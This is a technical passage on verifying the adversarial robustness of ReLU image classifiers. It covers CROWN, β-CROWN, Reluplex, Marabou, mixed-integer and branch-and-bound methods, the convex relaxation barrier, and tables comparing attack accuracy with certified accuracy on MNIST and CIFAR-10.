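If we flip two signs, the margin becomes c + ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), and its true minimum is c. CROWN chooses α = 1 for both neurons and gets c + 2x₁, which falls to c − 2. Gradient ascent lowers both slopes to 0 and recovers the exact bound, c. IBP also gets c, because a ReLU's output is never negative, so CROWN's fixed rule can give a looser bound than plain intervals.

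Linear bound propagation suits GPUs because it consists mainly of matrix multiplications, much like the forward and backward passes of training. A GPU can process many images, rival classes or neurons in one batch. Xu and colleagues contrast this with linear-programming solvers, which are slower and hard to run in parallel. The advantage grows in branch and bound, where a complete verifier divides one case into many subcases. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) explains that a GPU can bound thousands of these subcases at once.

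### The convex relaxation barrier

A linear program can use more constraints on each neuron than CROWN does. It keeps the upper line but replaces the single lower line with two constraints on the neuron's output h, namely h ≥ 0 and h ≥ z. These three constraints form a triangle, the smallest convex region that contains the ReLU's graph between l and u. The solver then minimises the margin over all inputs and hidden values that satisfy the constraints.

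The linear program also gives c − 3 for the example network. At x = (1, 0), both neurons receive z = 1 and output 1, but the triangle allows each to output 1.5, which lowers the margin to c − 3. The upper lines prevent the margin from going any lower.

α-CROWN agrees with the linear program because, with the same l and u for every neuron, the best slopes give exactly the linear program's bound. α-CROWN can give a tighter bound than a linear program that uses fixed, quickly computed values of l and u, because it can tighten those values while it optimises the slopes. But it can't give a tighter bound than a linear program that uses the best values of l and u that linear programming can find.

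Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, identified this last bound as a limit on every method that relaxes each ReLU separately over an interval of input values, including IBP, CROWN and α-CROWN. They also proved that dual methods, which penalise violations of the network's equations and optimise the penalty for each equation, reach the same limit, even when applied to the original problem without relaxing the ReLUs.

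Salman and colleagues computed the limit directly to see how much it matters in practice. They solved linear programs for the lower and upper bounds of each hidden neuron, then one for each rival class. The experiments took more than 22 years of CPU time on a cluster of 1,000 machines. One of the networks they tested was the MNIST network with 500 hidden neurons from the first section, at ε = 0.1.

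| Method | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|
| Bound propagation with fixed slopes | 32.50% |
| Best linear program | 39.86% |
| Complete verifier, with a time limit | 69.19% |

This network has a single hidden layer, so l and u are exact from the start and only better slopes can account for the 7 points between the first two rows. α-CROWN could gain at most those 7 points. The other 29 points or more lie beyond the barrier, except for any that come from a difference in the allowed region. The complete verifier clipped the region to valid pixel values, whereas Salman and colleagues define it without clipping, so their linear programs may have covered a larger region.

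The barrier has little effect on some networks. For a network with two hidden layers that had gone through certified training, bound propagation alone certified 81.68% at ε = 0.1, the best linear program certified 82.76%, and the exact robust accuracy was 85.55%. Training had evidently made simple bounds nearly tight on this network.

### Getting past the barrier

Each neuron's triangle does not account for how that neuron's input is related to the other neurons' inputs. In the example network, the upper line is exact only at z = −2 and z = 2. If the first neuron receives 2, the second must receive 0, where the upper line is off by 1. Everywhere on the edge x₁ = 1, the errors of the two upper lines add up to exactly 1, which is the difference between the lower bound c − 3 and the true minimum c − 2.

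A constraint on both outputs together removes this error:

h₁ + h₂ ≤ 1 + x₁.

The sum of the two neurons' outputs is at most 1 + x₁ everywhere in the square. If both neurons are active, the sum is 2x₁, which is at most 1 + x₁ because x₁ ≤ 1. If only one is active, the sum is x₁ + x₂ or x₁ − x₂, which is also at most 1 + x₁. If neither is active, the sum is 0. The margin is therefore at least c − 1 − x₁, which has a minimum of c − 2 over the square, so this bound proves robustness for all three robust inputs.

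*Beta-CROWN* (2021) describes kPoly and PRIMA, two tools that use such multi-neuron constraints, as among the strongest incomplete verifiers. But there are too many possible groups of neurons for a tool to constrain them all. A layer with 500 unstable neurons has 124,750 pairs and far more groups of three.

Constraints on single neurons can also overcome the barrier if they use more than the range of z. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) relaxes the weighted sum and the ReLU together, as one function of all the neuron's inputs. On the example network, such a relaxation includes h₁ ≤ 1 + x₂ and h₂ ≤ 1 − x₂, which both follow from x₁ ≤ 1. Adding them gives h₁ + h₂ ≤ 2, which yields the exact bound c − 2. The barrier therefore comes from relaxing the ReLU as a function of z alone, which discards how z depends on the inputs.

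### Radius, depth and unstable neurons

A larger radius loosens the bounds in two ways, since it makes more neurons unstable and widens the triangles of those that already are. Take a neuron that receives z₀ on the original image and anything from z₀ − r to z₀ + r within the allowed region. It is stable as long as r ≤ |z₀|. Beyond that point, the largest gap between the upper line and the ReLU is

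(r² − z₀²)/(2r).

For z₀ = 1, the gap is about 0.10 at r = 1.1 and 0.87 at r = 2.2. In the first layer, r is proportional to ε when no clipping applies, so doubling ε in this case makes the neuron's gap about nine times as large. For a network with one hidden layer, the error in CROWN's linear bound at any input is the sum of the neurons' gaps at that input, each multiplied by the absolute value of the neuron's coefficient in the margin. Every unstable neuron with a non-zero coefficient can therefore add to the error, and no neuron's error can cancel another's.

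Salman and colleagues tested one normally trained MNIST network, with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, at three radii.

| Radius | Attack accuracy, PGD | Certified, complete verifier | Certified, best linear program | Certified, fixed slopes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 89.94% | 86.52% | 73.59% | 64.89% |
| 0.03 | 79.63% | 51.33% | 34.30% | 24.15% |
| 0.05 | 46.63% | 5.96% | 2.05% | 0.61% |

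When the perturbation radius rose from 0.02 to 0.03, accuracy under attack fell by 10 points and the linear program's certified accuracy fell by 39. The complete verifier often ran out of time at 0.03, so the exact robust accuracy there is unknown. But the gap between exact robust accuracy and the linear program's certified accuracy still grew, from at most 16.3 points at 0.02 to at least 17.0 at 0.03. At 0.05, the linear program proved almost no images robust, although PGD failed to find adversarial examples for nearly half the images.

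In deeper networks, errors from one layer widen the intervals in the next. Suppose the example network had a second hidden layer containing the neuron ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − 2.5). The sum h₁ + h₂ never exceeds 2, so this neuron is always off. But CROWN's upper bound on the sum is 3, which gives an upper bound of 0.5 on the neuron's input, so CROWN would treat the neuron as unstable and add the error of another triangle to the margin. Salman and colleagues expect this build-up to be a particular problem for very deep and recurrent networks.

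CROWN's results fit this pattern. The average radius it certified on MNIST fell from 0.026 for a three-layer network to 0.010 for a four-layer one, both with 1,024 neurons per layer. This drop doesn't prove the pattern, because the deeper network may also have been less robust.

### Perturbations limited by Euclidean length

Bound propagation works less well when the limit applies to the Euclidean length of the whole change (an ℓ2 perturbation) instead of to each pixel. *SDP-CROWN* (Chiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) traces this to the shape of the allowed region. An ℓ2 ball of radius ρ in n dimensions fits inside a box with half-width ρ, but the box's corners are √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface, or 28 times as far for an MNIST image. Bounds that treat each coordinate separately have to hold for the whole box, including corners that no allowed perturbation can reach.

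The example network has the same problem if its inputs range over a disc of radius 1 instead of the square. The values z₁ and z₂ then fill a disc of radius √2, but bounding each one separately allows the whole square around that disc. CROWN's lower bound on the margin becomes c − x₁ − √2, which is about c − 2.41 at its lowest, while the true minimum is c − 2.

SDP-CROWN keeps the slopes of such a bound and recomputes its constant term so that the bound has to hold only over the ball. On the example, the constant improves from −√2 to −1, and the result is exact. The formula for the new constant comes from semidefinite programming (SDP), a kind of optimisation that can represent how neurons vary together. Solving a full semidefinite program takes time roughly proportional to the cube of the number of neurons, but SDP-CROWN adds only one parameter per layer to α-CROWN. Chiu and colleagues prove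 that the constant can improve by a factor of up to √n for a single ReLU layer centred at zero, but they rely on experiments for whole networks.

They tested nine networks on 200 images each. The Lipschitz column in the table gives results for a much simpler method. It multiplies together the maximum factor by which each layer can stretch a change to its input, and uses the product to bound how far the margin can fall.

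| Network | ℓ2 radius | PGD | SDP-CROWN | Gap in points | α-CROWN | Lipschitz |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, MLP | 1.0 | 54% | 32.5% | 21.5 | 1.5% | 29% |
| MNIST, ConvSmall | 0.3 | 84.5% | 81.5% | 3 | 0% | 77.5% |
| MNIST, ConvLarge | 0.3 | 84% | 79.5% | 4.5 | 0% | 77% |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A | 24/255 | 55.5% | 49% | 6.5 | 7.5% | 39% |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-B | 24/255 | 59.5% | 49.5% | 10 | 0% | 33% |
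| CIFAR-10, CNN-C | 24/255 | 47% | 42.5% | 4.5 | 24.5% | 36.5% |
| CIFAR-10, ConvSmall | 24/255 | 52.5% | 43.5% | 9 | 6% | 33% |
| CIFAR-10, ConvDeep | 24/255 | 50.5% | 46% | 4.5 | 22.5% | 39.5% |
| CIFAR-10, ConvLarge | 8/255 | 72.5% | 63.5% | 9 | 2.5% | 47.5% |

On eight of the nine networks, SDP-CROWN came within 10 points of the PGD figure, while α-CROWN proved little or nothing on most of them. On the largest network, which has about 65,000 neurons, SDP-CROWN took 73 seconds per image and α-CROWN took 47. It probably helped that Chiu and colleagues had retrained all nine networks to have small Lipschitz constants. They did this because the proofs would otherwise have been too weak to compare. The small constants also explain why the simple Lipschitz method beat α-CROWN on every network. The gains don't carry over to the ℓ∞ radii used elsewhere in this report, because the allowed region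 is already a box.

The small MNIST network, MLP, is the exception. SDP-CROWN fell 21.5 points short of the PGD figure on this network, and verifiers that combine bound propagation with branch and bound did better, proving 36% to 41% of images robust. A full semidefinite solver proved 53%, within a point of the PGD figure, so nearly all of SDP-CROWN's gap came from its loose bounds rather than from adversarial examples that PGD missed. The solver took about 0.3 hours per image, and Chiu and colleagues could not run it on any of the other eight networks.

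## How do complete verifiers settle a case, and what does it cost them?

Bound propagation left one robust input of the example network undecided, the one with c = 2.5. A complete verifier settles such inputs by splitting the problem into cases. Once it has fixed every ReLU as active or inactive, the network is linear, and a linear program can find the smallest margin exactly. *Learning to Split* (2025) notes that a network with N ReLUs has up to 2ᴺ combinations, so checking them all is rarely possible. Only unstable neurons add cases, because stable ones have just one possible state. Each unstable neuron can double the number of cases, so 20 can give about a million and 40 about a trillion. Complete verifiers differ mainly in how they avoid examining most of these cases.

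### The worst case

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proves that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. The problem is in NP because anyone can check an adversarial example quickly by running the network on it. The rest of the proof shows that a fast verifier would also solve 3-SAT, a standard hard problem in logic. A 3-SAT formula consists of n clauses, each with three literals (a literal is a variable or its negation). The question is whether some choice of true and false values makes at least one literal true in every clause.

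Let each variable be an input xⱼ, with 0 for false and 1 for true, and let 1 − xⱼ stand for its negation. One ReLU then evaluates a clause with literals q₁, q₂ and q₃:

y = 1 − ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃).

The result is 1 if at least one literal is 1, and 0 if all three are 0. This works only when the inputs are 0 or 1, since setting every input to 0.5 would give every clause the value 1, whatever the formula. Katz and colleagues add a small subnetwork to exclude such inputs, but as printed it outputs 0 at x = 0.5, which their condition allows. The proof is easy to repair. The sum ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) equals |x − ½|, which reaches ½ only at 0 and 1. For a formula with k variables, take a network with the margin

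m(x) = n + k/2 − Σ yᵢ − Σ |xⱼ − ½|

and let every input range over [0, 1], a radius of 0.5 around the all-grey input. The margin is never negative, and it reaches zero exactly at the assignments that satisfy the formula. Deciding whether this network is robust therefore means deciding whether the formula has a solution.

### Reluplex

Katz's group built a solver, Reluplex, despite this result. Given a set of constraints, it either finds values that satisfy all of them or proves that none exist. To test robustness, a user writes constraints that describe an allowed input whose margin is zero or negative. If Reluplex proves that no such input exists, the network is robust on that image.

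Reluplex extends simplex, a standard algorithm for linear programs. Simplex keeps a table of linear equations and a current value for every variable. It lets values break their bounds temporarily and repairs them one at a time. Reluplex also lets ReLU constraints break temporarily, by storing a neuron's input z and output h as separate variables so that h can differ from ReLU(z). It repairs broken bounds first, then any pairs where h still differs from ReLU(z).

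In the example network with c = 1.9, the solver searches for an input for which h₁ + h₂ is at least 1.9. Here is one sequence of repairs its rules allow.

| Step | x₁ | x₂ | z₁ | h₁ | z₂ | h₂ | Still wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | h₁ + h₂ is below 1.9 |
| Raise h₁ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.9 | 0 | 0 | h₁ should be 0 |
| Raise z₁ by raising x₁ | 1.9 | 0 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 0 | x₁ is above 1 |
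| Lower x₁, raise x₂ | 1 | 0.9 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 0.1 | 0 | h₂ should be 0.1 |
| Raise h₂ | 1 | 0.9 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | nothing |

The last row contains an adversarial example, (1, 0.9), whose margin is 1.9 − 2 = −0.1. The solver found it without splitting any neuron.

Repairs can also repeat endlessly, so after five repairs to the same pair, Reluplex splits that neuron and treats z ≥ 0 and z ≤ 0 as separate problems. The method is complete because even in the worst case, when it splits every neuron, only linear problems remain, and simplex can solve each of them.

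Reluplex also tightens the bounds on its variables during the search, which can fix a neuron's state without a split. For c = 2.5, the solver looks for an input with h₁ + h₂ ≥ 2.5. Neither output can exceed 2, so each must be at least 0.5, and both neurons must be active. But then h₁ + h₂ equals 2x₁, which is at most 2, so no such input exists. CROWN could not prove this case because it bounded the margin over the whole square, whereas Reluplex assumes that the margin is zero or negative and uses that assumption to tighten the bounds.

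Katz and colleagues tested the solver on 45 networks for an aircraft collision-avoidance system, each with five inputs and 300 ReLUs. After the solver split on about 10% of the ReLUs, tighter bounds often fixed the rest as active or inactive. For one safety property, it still took an average of 2.7 hours and about 37,000 splits per network to complete the proofs on 41 networks, and it timed out on the other four. That number of splits is a tiny fraction of the 2³⁰⁰ possible cases, but an MNIST classifier has 784 inputs instead of five.

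### Marabou 2.0

Marabou began as a new implementation of Reluplex and has since replaced much of it. *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that first simplifies the constraints and then alternates between tightening bounds and searching.

The program can tighten bounds in seven ways, including IBP, linear programming and mixed-integer programming. By default it uses CROWN's linear bounds, also called DeepPoly. It recomputes them whenever the search reaches a new subcase and immediately passes any tighter bounds to the solver. The complete verifier thus uses bound propagation, which is incomplete on its own, throughout its search.

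Marabou's default search procedure is now DeepSoI instead of Reluplex's repairs. DeepSoI keeps all the linear constraints satisfied and adds up how far the ReLUs are from being correct. For a single neuron, the smaller of h and h − z would measure this, since it is zero exactly when h equals 0 or z. If the total reaches zero, the current values describe a real input, which is a counterexample. DeepSoI lowers the total with a partly random search over the relaxed problem, and it provably converges to a solution if one exists. It also records how strongly each neuron affects the total, and Marabou splits the neuron with the largest effect.

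A split used to add new equations, which forced the simplex engine to rebuild its table. Marabou 2.0 avoids this by creating an extra variable for each ReLU in advance, equal to h − z and never negative. The solver then makes a neuron active by setting this variable's upper bound to zero, or inactive by setting the upper bound of h to zero. According to Wu and colleagues, this change cut the simplex engine's running time by more than half.

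Marabou can use several processors in two ways. In split-and-conquer mode, it divides a query into independent parts and divides them again when processors become idle. It splits the input ranges if the network has ten inputs or fewer, and splits on ReLUs if it has more, as with images. In portfolio mode, every processor works on the whole query with a different random seed, and one of them can finish early by chance.

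When Marabou finds no counterexample, it can write out a proof. The proof is a tree that branches at each split, and each leaf must contain a combination of the linear equations that the variables' bounds make impossible to satisfy. For c = 2.5 with both neurons active, for example, the equations give h₁ + h₂ − 2x₁ = 0, but the bounds h₁ + h₂ ≥ 2.5 and x₁ ≤ 1 force the left side to be at least 0.5. A separate checker confirms each leaf and any bounds that Marabou derived along the way. Marabou cannot yet produce proofs when using some of its features, including the parallel modes.

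### A binary variable for each unstable neuron

Mixed-integer programming leaves the case splits to a general optimiser. Tjeng and colleagues give every unstable neuron a variable a, which is 1 if the neuron is active and 0 if it is inactive. For a neuron with input z between l and u and output h, the constraints are

h ≥ z, h ≥ 0, h ≤ z − l(1 − a), h ≤ u·a, a ∈ {0, 1}.

If a = 1, the third constraint becomes h ≤ z, which combined with the first gives h = z. If a = 0, the second and fourth constraints give h = 0, and the first then requires z ≤ 0. Stable neurons need no binary variable. The optimiser searches for an allowed input at which another class's score exceeds the true class's.

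The optimiser begins by letting each binary variable a take any value from 0 to 1. Eliminating a from the constraints then gives h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), the upper side of the triangle from the previous section. For the example network, this step gives c − 3, the same bound as CROWN, with x = (1, 0) and both binary variables at ¾. The optimiser then solves the problem twice, with one of these variables fixed first at 0 and then at 1, which is equivalent to splitting the neuron.

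Loose values of l and u weaken this first step. Katz and colleagues compared Reluplex with the commercial optimiser Gurobi on eight simple queries, and their encoding for Gurobi used one very large constant M in place of every l and u. Gurobi solved three queries in a second each and timed out on the other five after four hours. Reluplex solved all eight in at most 93 seconds each. With M = 1,000, the first bound on the example network would be c − 1,001 instead of c − 3, so the encoding may explain some of Gurobi's failures.

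Tjeng's group computes the bounds in stages to save time. It starts with interval arithmetic, then uses linear programming to refine the bounds only for neurons that still look unstable. Stable neurons don't need further refinement because their constraints are already exact. The group measured what each step saved on a small convolutional MNIST network trained with a certified method, at ε = 0.1.

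| Version of the verifier | Mean time per image | Mean number of search nodes |
|---|---|---|
| Complete method | 3.52 s | 1.91 |
| Linear programming for all bounds | 7.77 s | 1.91 |
| Bounds that hold for every valid image | 57.96 s | 649.63 |

The last version computes l and u once for all possible images instead of for the small region around each test image, and its time excludes an hour of initial computation. Its bounds leave many more neurons unstable, and the search grows more than 300-fold. With the full method, at least half the images needed no search. The number of unstable neurons thus affects how much computation verification takes much more than the size of the network does, which is why Tjeng and colleagues could verify networks with over 100,000 ReLUs. The MNIST network from the first section, on which the same verifier often ran out of time, has only 500 hidden neurons.

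### Branch and bound on the example network

Branch and bound can also work without a linear-programming solver. The verifier computes a lower bound on the margin over the whole allowed region. If the bound is positive, the case is verified. Otherwise, the verifier splits an unstable neuron and computes a new bound for each half, repeating this until every subcase has a positive bound or it finds a counterexample. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) also describes Reluplex as a branch-and-bound method that uses a relaxed satisfiability problem instead of a lower bound.

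For c = 2.5, CROWN's bounds lead to the following search.

| Subcase | Lower bound as a function of the input | Minimum | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No split | 0.5 − x₁ | −0.5 | split the first neuron |
| First inactive | 1.5 − 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ | 0.5 | proved |
| First active | 1.5 − 1.5x₁ − 0.5x₂ | −0.5 | split the second neuron |
| Both active | 2.5 − 2x₁ | 0.5 | proved |
| First active, second inactive | 2.5 − x₁ − x₂ | 0.5 | proved |

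The search ends with three subcases, each with a margin of at least 0.5, so the input is robust. Two unstable neurons have four combinations of states, but the second neuron does not need to be split when the first is inactive.

The table also shows why a time limit leaves some inputs undecided. If the verifier stops after the first split, it has proved one half of the problem, but the lower bound for the whole region is the lower of the two halves' bounds, −0.5, the same as at the start. A proof must cover every subcase, so a search that has proved 99,999 of 100,000 subcases when time runs out still returns "undecided", unless it has found a counterexample in the last one.

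For c = 1.9, the bound before any split is −0.1 − x₁, which is lowest on the edge x₁ = 1. A verifier can run the network at a point on this edge, such as (1, 1), where the margin is −0.1. That point is a counterexample, so the search ends before the first split. A verifier that skipped this check would find the same point after two splits, because the margin is then linear in each subcase and the verifier can compute its minimum exactly.

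### β-CROWN

Every split adds a condition, such as z ≥ 0 for an active neuron. CROWN uses the condition to fix the neuron's state, but ignores it when minimising the final linear function over the whole allowed region. This did not matter for c = 2.5, but it does for the version of the network with flipped signs, whose margin is c + ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂). With c = 1, the margin is never below 1. α-CROWN proves this without splitting, but suppose a verifier splits both neurons anyway. In the subcase where both are active, the margin is 1 + 2x₁. CROWN minimises this over the whole square and gets −1, at x₁ = −1, where neither neuron is active. The bound is negative and no neuron is left to split, so branch and bound with plain CROWN cannot settle this case and is therefore not complete.

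β-CROWN, which *Beta-CROWN* introduced, brings the condition back as a penalty. For an active neuron it subtracts βz from the lower bound, with β ≥ 0. Everywhere in the subcase, z is non-negative, so the subtraction can only lower the function and the bound stays valid. For an inactive neuron it adds βz, which is never positive there. The method inserts these terms during the backward pass, layer by layer, and then chooses the multipliers together with the lower slopes α:

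best bound = max over α and β of min over x′ of (v(α, β)·x′ + d(α, β)).

In the flipped network, setting both multipliers to 1 turns 1 + 2x₁ into 1 + 2x₁ − z₁ − z₂ = 1, which is the exact minimum. Gradient ascent optimises the multipliers, as it does the slopes, and every β ≥ 0 gives a sound bound. With l and u fixed, the best choice of α and β gives the same bound as a linear program that includes the split conditions. Like α-CROWN, the method can give a tighter bound than the linear program by also optimising l and u.

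The multipliers also let the verifier detect subcases that contain no inputs. In the previous section, CROWN treated the second-layer neuron ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − 2.5) as unstable, although it is always off. If a verifier assumes that all three neurons are active, the third neuron's condition is 2x₁ − 2.5 ≥ 0, which no input satisfies. Its penalty term, β(2.5 − 2x₁), is at least 0.5β everywhere in the square, so the bound grows without limit as β increases and the verifier can discard the subcase. This lets β-CROWN make branch and bound complete without a linear-programming solver.

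*Beta-CROWN* compares verifiers on 100 cases, each with its own radius and rival class, for a CIFAR-10 network called Base. Some verifiers often reached the time limit of one hour per case.

| Verifier | How it bounds a subcase | Mean time | Mean number of branches |
|---|---|---|---|
| BaBSR | linear program | 2,368 s | 1,021 |
| Fast-and-Complete | linear bounds without split conditions | 695 s | 119,523 |
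| β-CROWN, BaBSR branching | linear bounds with split conditions | 226 s | 509,609 |
| β-CROWN, FSB branching | linear bounds with split conditions | 118 s | 208,018 |

The linear-programming version took more than two seconds per branch. β-CROWN with the same branching rule took less than half a millisecond, because a GPU bounds many subcases at once. The figures for the first two verifiers come from other papers, so hardware differences account for an unknown part of the gap, but they are unlikely to explain all of a factor of 5,000.

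In the last row, β-CROWN handles about 1,760 branches per second. At that rate, 2³⁰ subcases would take about a week and 2⁴⁰ about 20 years. Speed alone can't overcome this exponential worst case, so tighter bounds and better choices of which neuron to split remain important. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* describes one extension, BICCOS, which learns extra constraints from logical implications in the search tree and uses them to tighten the bounds before the first split.

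### Choosing which neuron to split

A good split can settle one of the two subcases immediately, while a bad one leaves both as hard as the original problem. The BaBSR branching rule uses the current bounds to estimate how much each split would help, then picks the neuron with the highest estimate. FSB takes the few neurons with the highest BaBSR estimates, computes the new bounds for each split, and keeps the best. *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (2026) describes FSB as the strongest rule in the verifier α,β-CROWN, and the rule based on each neuron's effect in DeepSoI as the strongest in Marabou.

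*Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (Li, Song and Li, 2026) proposes a rule, DRG, that uses a failed proof to choose which neuron to split. When a bound is negative, the verifier uses the signs of the coefficients in the underlying linear function to find its lowest point, x*. If the network misclassifies x*, the verifier has found a counterexample and stops. Otherwise, the negative value is an artefact of the relaxation. To find the neuron most responsible, DRG multiplies the gap between each neuron's upper line and its true output at x* by the size of the neuron's coefficient in the bound, then splits the neuron with the largest product. Neurons for which the bound uses the lower line score zero, because α-CROWN can already adjust that line's slope.

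A neuron with a wide input interval does not necessarily have a large gap at x*. In the paper's example, one neuron's input ranges from −2 to 18 and another's from −4 to 4. At x*, the first neuron's input is 8 and its upper line is off by 1, while the second's input is 0 and its upper line is off by 2. A rule based on width would split the first neuron, even though the second causes twice the error.

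In the example network with c = 2.5, the first bound does not depend on x₂. Under the paper's convention, x₂ then takes the lower end of its range, so x* is (1, −1). At this point the second neuron receives 2, where its upper line is exact, and the first receives 0, where its upper line is off by 1. DRG therefore splits the first neuron. In the half where that neuron is active, x* moves to (1, 1). Only the second neuron has a gap there, so DRG splits it next, which produces the search in the table above.

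On larger networks the results were mixed. This table gives the mean number of branches, with the median in brackets.

| Network | BaBSR | DRG | FSB |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 Deep | 1,699 (1) | 8 (0) | 6 (0) |
| CIFAR-10 Wide | 33,533 (5) | 52,884 (4) | 19,768 (3) |
| CIFAR-10 Base | 63,474 (52) | 48,757 (50) | 34,936 (32) |
| MNIST ConvBig | 911 (0) | 996 (0) | 651 (0) |

DRG needed far fewer branches than BaBSR on Deep, but more on Wide and slightly more on the MNIST network. FSB had the lowest mean number of branches on all four networks. Although testing candidates takes extra computation, FSB also had the lowest mean running time on every network except Deep, where it averaged 10.3 seconds and DRG averaged 7.1. The median branch counts are much smaller than the means because a few very hard images account for nearly all the branches, so a rule that does badly on two or three of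 those images can have a worse mean than its competitors.

The order in which a verifier visits the subcases also matters, but mainly for images that are not robust, because for a robust image it has to close every subcase anyway. In *Adaptive Branch-and-Bound Tree Exploration for Neural Network Verification*, Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe a verifier that starts with the subcases that seem most likely to contain a counterexample, those with a strongly negative bound that were reached after many splits. They report speedups of up to 15.2 times on MNIST and 24.7 times on CIFAR-10.

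### One pipeline

Attacks, bounds and complete search are now stages of the same program. The α,β-CROWN tutorial by Li and colleagues describes the usual sequence. The program first runs PGD from a large batch of starting points, then a single pass of bound propagation. These two stages resemble SuperSimple, the competition entrant from the first section. Branch and bound begins only if neither stage settles the case, and it reuses the bounds on hidden neurons from the second stage. The program also attacks the subcases during the search, since a counterexample can be easier to find in a smaller region.

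The tutorial covers control systems, which often have few inputs, and its version of branch and bound splits the input ranges. This doesn't work for images, because halving the range of every pixel in an MNIST image just once would produce 2⁷⁸⁴ pieces. Verifiers for image classifiers split neurons instead.

Running the stages in this order saves time because each stage is slower than the one before but has fewer images left to settle. On the example network, PGD with random starts settles c = 1.9, and CROWN settles c = 3.5 and c = 4.5. Branch and bound then needs two splits to settle the remaining case, c = 2.5.

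With all four inputs settled, the exact robust accuracy is 75%. A user who ran only one method on this network could have reported a very different number. The table gives each method's margin or bound for each input.

| Method | c = 1.9 | c = 2.5 | c = 3.5 | c = 4.5 | Reported accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD from the centre | 1.9 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 100% |
| Exact smallest margin | −0.1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 75% |
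| CROWN | −1.1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 50% |
| IBP | −2.1 | −1.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 25% |

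## How far apart are the robustness figures for the same trained network?

On the toy network, the reported accuracies ranged from 25% to 100%. On real MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, the gap between accuracy under attack and verified accuracy ranges from zero to about 75 percentage points, depending on the network, the radius and the verifier. This gap consists of images that the attack couldn't break and the verifier couldn't prove robust. Wherever a longer search has settled most of these images, the majority turned out to be robust, so the gap is usually due more to missing proofs than to missed attacks. However, on one MNIST network with a large radius, missed attacks made PGD's figure almost ten points too high.

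### 536 disputed images

Tjeng and colleagues measured both kinds of error in one experiment. They ran PGD and their mixed-integer verifier on the same networks and compared the results with the best certified figures published by other researchers. The verifier ran on eight CPU cores with 8 GB of memory and a time limit of 1,200 seconds per image.

One of their networks, LPd-CNN-A, is a small CIFAR-10 classifier tested at ε = 2/255. It has two convolutional layers, one fully connected layer of 100 neurons and 6,244 ReLUs in total. Its certified training tightened the same kind of bound the earlier certificate relies on, so the comparison favours the certificate.

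| Outcome on the CIFAR-10 test set | Images out of 10,000 |
|---|---|
| The network misclassifies the original image | 3,914 |
| The original or PGD's image fools the network | 4,823 |
| The complete verifier has an adversarial example | 4,984 |
| The complete verifier has no proof of robustness | 5,020 |
| The earlier certificate gives no proof of robustness | 5,359 |

(The third row includes the images that the network misclassifies without any perturbation.)

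PGD and the earlier certificate left 536 images undecided. The complete verifier found adversarial examples for 161 of them and proved another 339 robust. It ran out of time on the remaining 36.

PGD reported a robust accuracy of 51.77%, the certificate guaranteed 46.41%, and the exact value lies between 49.80% and 50.16%. PGD therefore missed adversarial examples for 161 to 197 images (1.61 to 1.97 percentage points), and the certificate failed on 339 to 375 robust images (3.39 to 3.75 points). Even if all 36 undecided images have adversarial examples, the certificate's failures account for 63% of the gap between the two figures.

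### Larger radii on MNIST

The same experiment covered ten other combinations of network and radius. The table converts the paper's error rates to accuracies and leaves out the MNIST network with 500 hidden neurons, whose figures appear in the first section. A single value in the fourth column means the verifier reached an answer for every test image.

| Network and training | Radius | PGD | Complete verifier | Best earlier certificate |
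|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small CNN, certified | 0.1 | 95.89% | 95.62% | 94.18% |
| MNIST, small CNN, certified | 0.2 | 90.46% | 89.32% | 82.50% |
| MNIST, small CNN, certified | 0.3 | 77.30% | 74.21% | 64.97% |
| MNIST, small CNN, certified | 0.4 | 60.78% | 51.02% | 37.51% |
| MNIST, large CNN, certified | 0.1 | 97.38% | 97.26–97.27% | 95.55% |
| MNIST, large CNN, certified | 0.3 | 80.30% | 75.81–75.88% | 58.02% |
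| MNIST, two layers of 200, adversarial | 0.1 | 90.97% | 90.26% | 84.59% |
| MNIST, small CNN, adversarial | 0.1 | 95.90% | 92.79–95.79% | none |
| CIFAR-10, small CNN, certified | 2/255 | 51.77% | 49.80–50.16% | 46.41% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet, certified | 8/255 | 23.48% | 22.40–22.71% | 21.48% |

In every MNIST row with an exact figure, the certificate was further from it than PGD was. For the large CNN at 0.3, PGD was about 4.5 points too high and the certificate almost 18 points too low. On the CIFAR-10 ResNet, PGD and the certificate differ by only two points, but the network classifies just 27.07% of the original images correctly. Most test images therefore count as failures under any method, which leaves little room for the figures to differ. The gap is split almost evenly between missed attacks (0.77 to 1.08 points) and missing proofs (0.92 to 1.23 points).

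PGD misses a larger share of vulnerable images as the radius grows. Among the images that the small MNIST CNN classifies correctly but that have an adversarial example within the radius, PGD found one for 89% at 0.1, 82% at 0.2, 79% at 0.3 and 57% at 0.4. Each figure comes from a separate network trained for that radius, so the trend combines the effects of radius and training.

To find out which adversarial examples PGD misses, Tjeng and colleagues used their verifier to compute the exact distance from each image to its nearest adversarial example. They then ran PGD once per image from a random start. PGD nearly always succeeded when the distance was small, but its success rate fell sharply as the distance approached ε. Their explanation is that PGD succeeds only if it starts at a point from which its steps lead to an adversarial example. If the nearest adversarial example lies just inside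 the edge of the allowed region, few starting points are likely to lead there. At the same distance, PGD also did worse on the networks trained for larger radii, so distance doesn't fully explain the misses.

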